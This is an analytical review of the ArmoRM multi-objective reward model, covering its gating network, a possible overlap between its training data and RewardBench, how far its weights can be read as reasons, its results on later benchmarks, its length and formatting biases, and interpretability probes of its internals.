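The EMNLP paper adds a version with fixed weights that was not in the June preprint. Wang and colleagues learned one weight per objective from the same pairs and used those weights for every prompt. Replacing the fixed weights with the gating network raised Chat Hard by 14.5 points, Reasoning by 4.8, and Safety by 2.0, with small losses on Chat and Prior Sets. Chat Hard accounts for 3.2 of the 4.1 points gained overall.

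Many of the Chat Hard pairs set a correct answer against a polished answer to a slightly different question. The gating network doesn't take either answer as input, so it can't detect the mismatch. It must be shifting weight towards ratings that already reflect the mismatch, perhaps instruction-following. But on one set of such pairs, built from similar prompts, ArmoRM chose correctly only 67.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a general chat model that scored far lower overall.

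The 19 ratings helped much less without the gating network. With fixed weights, they improved on the starting model by only 1.3 points and made Chat Hard slightly worse. The paper also doesn't test an equally large network trained on the same million pairs to produce a score directly. That network might have done just as well, so we can't tell whether named ratings help at all. ArmoRM's results do show that a reward model can use named ratings and still be highly accurate, which is useful if the names can be trusted.

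### A shared source of mathematics problems

Part of the Reasoning gain may come from training data that shares a source with the benchmark. RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs use incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. ArmoRM's gating data includes 80,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues call PRM-Phase-2 and credit to the same paper. RewardBench gives mathematics and code equal weight in its Reasoning score, so these 447 pairs determine half of it.

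A common source doesn't prove that the training data included any test pairs, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking for overlap. Even without shared pairs, training on similar problems and mistakes could help the model on the test.

Other models have had accidental overlap between their training data and benchmark material. In the GitHub note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, natolambert reported that some top RewardBench models had trained on a dataset containing material from the benchmark.

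The overlap could not explain all of ArmoRM's success. Even if ArmoRM got every mathematics pair right, it must have scored at least 94.6% on code to reach its Reasoning score of 97.3. Without Reasoning, ArmoRM scores 86.6, still clearly ahead of the starting model at 82.8 and GPT-4 Turbo at 83.5. But Nemotron-4 extends its lead over ArmoRM, scoring 88.0, and the version with fixed weights falls to 82.7, no better than the starting model.

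### Can the weights be read as reasons?

In ArmoRM's model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues print the weights for one prompt, a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The three largest, ignoring their signs, are:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The verbosity correction changes only the weight on verbosity, so the 0.199 comes from the gating network itself. The network assigns about a fifth of the total weight to code complexity for a question unrelated to code.

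The model card includes a check that the 19 ratings, multiplied by their weights and added together, reproduce the score, so the breakdown accounts for the whole score. But "code complexity" can be a reason for the score only if that rating measures code complexity. ArmoRM learned the rating only from CodeUltraFeedback. When the response is a list of synonyms, the rating is still a combination of the same 4,096 numbers, and it could reflect almost anything about the response.

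The gating network also wasn't trained to produce weights that make sense to people. It was trained to predict choices, so it could give weight to any output that helped. When two ratings rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the score, so the training data can't be used to determine which should have it. This is likely to be common in ArmoRM because its ratings all come from a model trained to give one overall score.

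The names are more convincing for ratings that ArmoRM learned from similar prompts. The synonyms prompt comes from HelpSteer's validation set, and the card gives both predicted and human ratings for one response. On the scale from 0 to 4, ArmoRM predicted 2.8 for helpfulness (the human rating was 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). All five predictions are below the human ratings, but they separate the high ratings from the low ones. This is only one response, though, and it has no human rating to compare with its predicted code complexity.

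Wang and colleagues could reply that a rating with a large weight may still have little influence. A rating's contribution to the choice between two responses is its weight multiplied by the difference between their scores. If two lists of synonyms differed by 0.01 in predicted code complexity and by 0.20 in instruction-following, the contributions would be about 0.002 and 0.016, so instruction-following would matter far more. That is a good reason to look at contributions instead of weights, but the card doesn't give the code complexity rating, so we can't tell from the example how much it mattered.

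They could also point out that the strange weight is visible, so a developer can investigate it or set it to zero. This is a fair defence of ArmoRM as a tool for finding faults, but it is less reassuring about the weights that look reasonable, because the same training produced them. A developer would have no reason to suspect a large weight on "honesty", even if that rating mostly tracked a confident tone.

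Wang and colleagues report no test of whether people understand the weights or can use them to predict ArmoRM's mistakes. They warn that malicious users could exploit this transparency to find the model's weaknesses. An easy experiment would be to switch off the five code ratings for prompts that don't involve code. If accuracy fell, those ratings must have carried information that their names don't describe.

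## What others found when they tested and used ArmoRM

Researchers have since built several benchmarks harder than RewardBench, and ArmoRM's accuracy on them is middling. In the broadest comparison, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a team at the AI company Skywork tested ArmoRM on seven benchmarks alongside their own new reward models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

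| Benchmark | What it tests | ArmoRM (8B) | Skywork-V2 (0.6B) | Skywork-V2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Better of two responses | 90.4 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly, one right answer among four | 66.5 | 61.3 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | Agreement with human votes | 60.6 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Right against wrong answers | 60.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 49 everyday and safety scenarios | 64.6 | 74.5 | 86.4 |
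| RM-Bench | Small errors, with style varied | 69.2 | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult questions | 59.7 | 67.6 | 80.0 |
| Average | | 67.4 | 70.9 | 85.8 |

ArmoRM scores clearly higher than the smallest Skywork model on RewardBench. But the Skywork model, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, scores higher on five of the other six benchmarks.

The Skywork models return a single score and use ordinary Bradley-Terry training. They differ from earlier models in their data, which consists of 26 million preference pairs selected with the help of human annotators and language models. A preliminary 8-billion-parameter version trained on only about 290,000 of these pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. ArmoRM's gating network was trained on about a million pairs. The two projects differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that named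 ratings made ArmoRM less accurate, but a reward model can evidently do very well without them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the Allen Institute's replacement for its earlier benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random scoring would get 25%. The 8B Skywork model also ranked first here, at 84.1, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

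ArmoRM did better on helpfulness than on harmlessness in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which ranked it 11th overall among 19 judges, including general chat models such as GPT-4o. It picked the more helpful of two responses 78.7% of the time, the seventh-best result. On harmlessness it was right 66.3% of the time and came 13th, although it had scored above 90 on RewardBench's Safety category. Unlike RewardBench, RMB also includes pairs where both responses are harmless and one is better. Such pairs are also harder to label. Human annotators agreed with RMB's GPT-4 labels on 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs they checked, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench's.

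### Did a high rank lead to better language models?

Higher RewardBench scores don't seem to predict better trained language models, at least near the top of the ranking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reports a negative correlation between the top reward models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the language models trained with them.

ArmoRM was one of nine reward models in that experiment. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model chose among the responses, and the team used its choices to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. The team then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings below come from 12,190 votes.

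| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (highest) | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| ArmoRM (fifth of nine) | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| No further training | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (lowest) | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Training with ArmoRM raised the score by 11 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 51.6% of votes against the untrained model. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true gain could be zero. Nemotron-4, which had narrowly beaten ArmoRM on RewardBench, came last.

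Accuracy on human votes was a better predictor of the final Arena scores, especially accuracy in the categories where a reward model did worst, which had a correlation of 0.80 with those scores. LMArena suggests that a language model in training can exploit any weak area, so a good average offers little protection. The exact correlation is uncertain because the test covered only nine reward models and one training method.

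Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness better for some uses than for others. In best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, the scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers then trained a language model with PPO, using 17 different reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as their base model and training prompts matched those of the language model. Reward models built on a different base often gave little or no improvement, even with top scores.

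ArmoRM's score of 66.5 falls within that flat range, so for PPO, how it ranks among moderately good reward models may matter less than whether the language model being trained is closely related to Llama-3 8B.

### Is ArmoRM still biased towards long answers?

PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, judges by length. On the harder prompts in the human-vote data, it agreed with the voters 59.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for ArmoRM.

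ArmoRM appears to measure more than length. It matched the voters' overall ranking of 20 language models far more closely than the length baseline did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.34. When one answer was right and the other wrong, ArmoRM scored 61% and the baseline 46%. But on individual votes, ArmoRM did less than one percentage point better than the baseline.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests style more directly. It uses right and wrong answers, most of them written by GPT-4o, and has three versions of each: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate.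 A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| ArmoRM's starting model | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| DPA's reward model | 56.3 | 60.8 | 59.2 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
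| Skywork-V2 (8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |

ArmoRM's accuracy drops by 24.6 points from easy to hard, so style still affects it a lot, but its starting model's accuracy drops by 43.2 points. The two are almost equally accurate when styles match, as one would expect if ArmoRM's training had mainly reduced the influence of style.

However, the two rows come from different papers, which report different scores for other models that appear in both. On hard comparisons, the later paper's scores are 6.7 points higher for one reward model and 12.1 points higher for another. ArmoRM's advantage over its starting model on these comparisons is 12.5 points, so a difference in testing could account for most of it. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from the gating network or the new training data instead of the verbosity correction.

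DPA's reward model is slightly more accurate when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, but it is not very accurate in any condition and ranked 29th of 36. Liu, Yao and colleagues say they compare outputs element by element when a model produces several, so it is unclear how they turned ten ratings into one verdict.

### What happened to length in training

The best-known use of ArmoRM is in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced a variant of DPO with the same name. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen earlier copy. SimPO drops the copy and uses the average log probability per token, so a response gets no advantage from length alone. Meng, Xia and Chen used ArmoRM to rank responses for training Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model, and tested the resulting model on AlpacaEval 2.

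| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 38.1% | 65.9% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 51.1% | 72.4% |
| Average length in characters | 1,571 | 1,833 |

Answers became 17% longer, but most of the improvement remained after the adjustment for length. The model also did better in human votes, rising from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena and becoming the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. ArmoRM and Gemma have different base models, a mismatch that hurt Malik and colleagues' PPO runs but did not prevent these gains. SimPO may be less sensitive to the mismatch because it learns from a fixed set of ranked responses.

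This is good evidence that ArmoRM can produce useful training data, but weaker evidence about verbosity bias. SimPO itself limits length. When Meng and colleagues removed its division by length, answers got longer in most cases and win rates fell. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO and a different reward model, PairRM, its answers became 4% shorter. Since Gemma and Llama differ in other ways, ArmoRM may not be why Gemma's answers got longer. To find out, one would have to train the same model on ArmoRM's rankings with and without the verbosity correction.

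### Correcting one bias at a time

Two papers that Xiong co-authored in September 2024 show why correcting for verbosity is not enough. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models on RewardBench often favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biased data making up less than 1% of the training set was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Language models trained or selected with that reward model then used the format more.

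ArmoRM's verbosity correction removes a preference for bulleted lists only to the extent that lists correlate with verbosity. If two responses have the same predicted verbosity but one has more bold text, both get the same correction, so any bias towards bold text remains.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking*, tried to remove such biases without naming them. They added training pairs that contrast a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt. The response to the prompt is always labeled as better, even if it was rejected in the original data. Long or heavily formatted responses are then labeled better in some pairs and worse in others, so length and formatting no longer predict the label. RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with DPO on the new reward model's choices had a length-adjusted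 win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.5%.

An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to list the biases in advance. But the added pairs are easy in one respect, because the losing response is off topic. They teach the reward model to check relevance, but may do less to help it tell a correct short answer from a polished wrong one.

A few small tests of ArmoRM are consistent with these findings. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared ArmoRM's scores for responses with the same content but different length, formatting or tone. The average effect of length was close to zero (−0.02 standard deviations), while Markdown formatting raised the score by 0.91 standard deviations and a confident tone raised it by 2.40. However, the length test used only three pairs of responses, and the other two tests used two pairs each.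 Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias, so these results are only a reason to run a larger test.

### Looking inside ArmoRM

Nadaf also asked whether the parts of the network that seem to produce ArmoRM's score are the ones it depends on. A reward model of this kind has 32 layers, each with two main parts, and every part adds a list of numbers to a running total. If *h* is the final total, *cⱼ* is what part *j* added and *w* is the direction that turns *h* into a score, then leaving aside the input embedding and constants,

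$$w\cdot h=\sum_{j=1}^{64} w\cdot c_j$$

Each term in the sum is that part's apparent contribution. The alternative, an intervention called activation patching, is to run the network on the preferred response, replace one part's output with its output for the rejected response, and measure how much the score changes.

Across about 695 RewardBench pairs, the largest apparent contributions usually came from the last layers. The final layer's feed-forward part ranked in the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. But apparent contribution did not predict the effect of patching. Their rank correlation was −0.28 for helpfulness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety, an average of −0.027.

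That average comes from only three pairs, one for each quality, because patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair. The general point is still plausible, because later parts of a network can compensate for a change in one part, while a change in an early layer affects everything after it. Nadaf found a similar mismatch in a reward model with a single output.

Neither measurement uses ArmoRM's actual weights. The library's default direction is the plain average of the 19 objectives, whereas ArmoRM's score uses the gates *gᵢ(x)* and the verbosity correction:

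$$w_{\text{default}}=\frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19}w_i,\qquad w_{\text{ArmoRM}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{19}g_i(x)\,(w_i-\lambda_i w_{\text{verbose}})$$

In the default direction, the five code ratings make up 26% of the weight on every prompt, and verbosity has a positive weight. The experiment therefore examines the network beneath the ratings and doesn't show whether the gating network's weights are good explanations. Repeating the experiment with the second formula would be easy, since the gates are known for each prompt.

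The same problem affects Nadaf's comparison with a Skywork reward model. ArmoRM used more varied parts of the network for different kinds of pairs, and its preferences formed earlier and less consistently across layers. Nadaf attributes this to the 19 objectives and the gating network. But the default direction leaves out the gates, and ArmoRM's underlying network was frozen before the objectives were added. Running the test on ArmoRM's starting model would show whether the difference was already there.

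### Are the ratings really separate?

Two ratings that always rise and fall together give no more information than one. Nadaf's library partly checks for this overlap in ArmoRM by measuring the cosine similarity between the model's internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so at least two of these qualities are almost the same internally, while others are more distinct. The check covers only four qualities, and a high similarity between two directions doesn't show what either of them measures.

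Liu, Yao and colleagues studied the Nemotron-4 340B reward model, which also gives named ratings. They plotted its correctness and verbosity ratings for the short and detailed answers in RM-Bench. Right answers had higher correctness ratings at both lengths only for safety prompts, where right and wrong answers differ greatly. On mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily, so the correctness rating often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nemotron is a different model from ArmoRM, but it learned from ratings much like HelpSteer's, so ArmoRM's correctness rating may well have the same problem.

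### What later reward models changed

Some successors kept the ratings but not the 19 outputs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses to compare the two kinds of training fairly. Neither was clearly better. Their best model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, returns a single score. It first learned to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained on the choices with a Bradley-Terry loss that gave more weight to strong preferences. It averaged 71.6 on Liu, Zeng and colleagues' seven benchmarks, compared with ArmoRM's 67.4, but its score fell much more than ArmoRM's from easy to hard on RM-Bench, by 44.4 points.

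Other researchers modified the loss function or the output layer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several such variants of Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model, and all had a lower average score than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

Like ArmoRM, *MiCRo* (2025), which Tong Zhang and Han Zhao co-authored, weights several scores by context, but it doesn't use ratings on named attributes. It learns a mixture of Bradley-Terry models from ordinary pairwise choices, then trains a router to adjust their weights to the context. This avoids the cost of collecting ratings and lets the model represent groups of people with different preferences. But the components are unnamed, so a developer has to work out afterwards what each one rewards.
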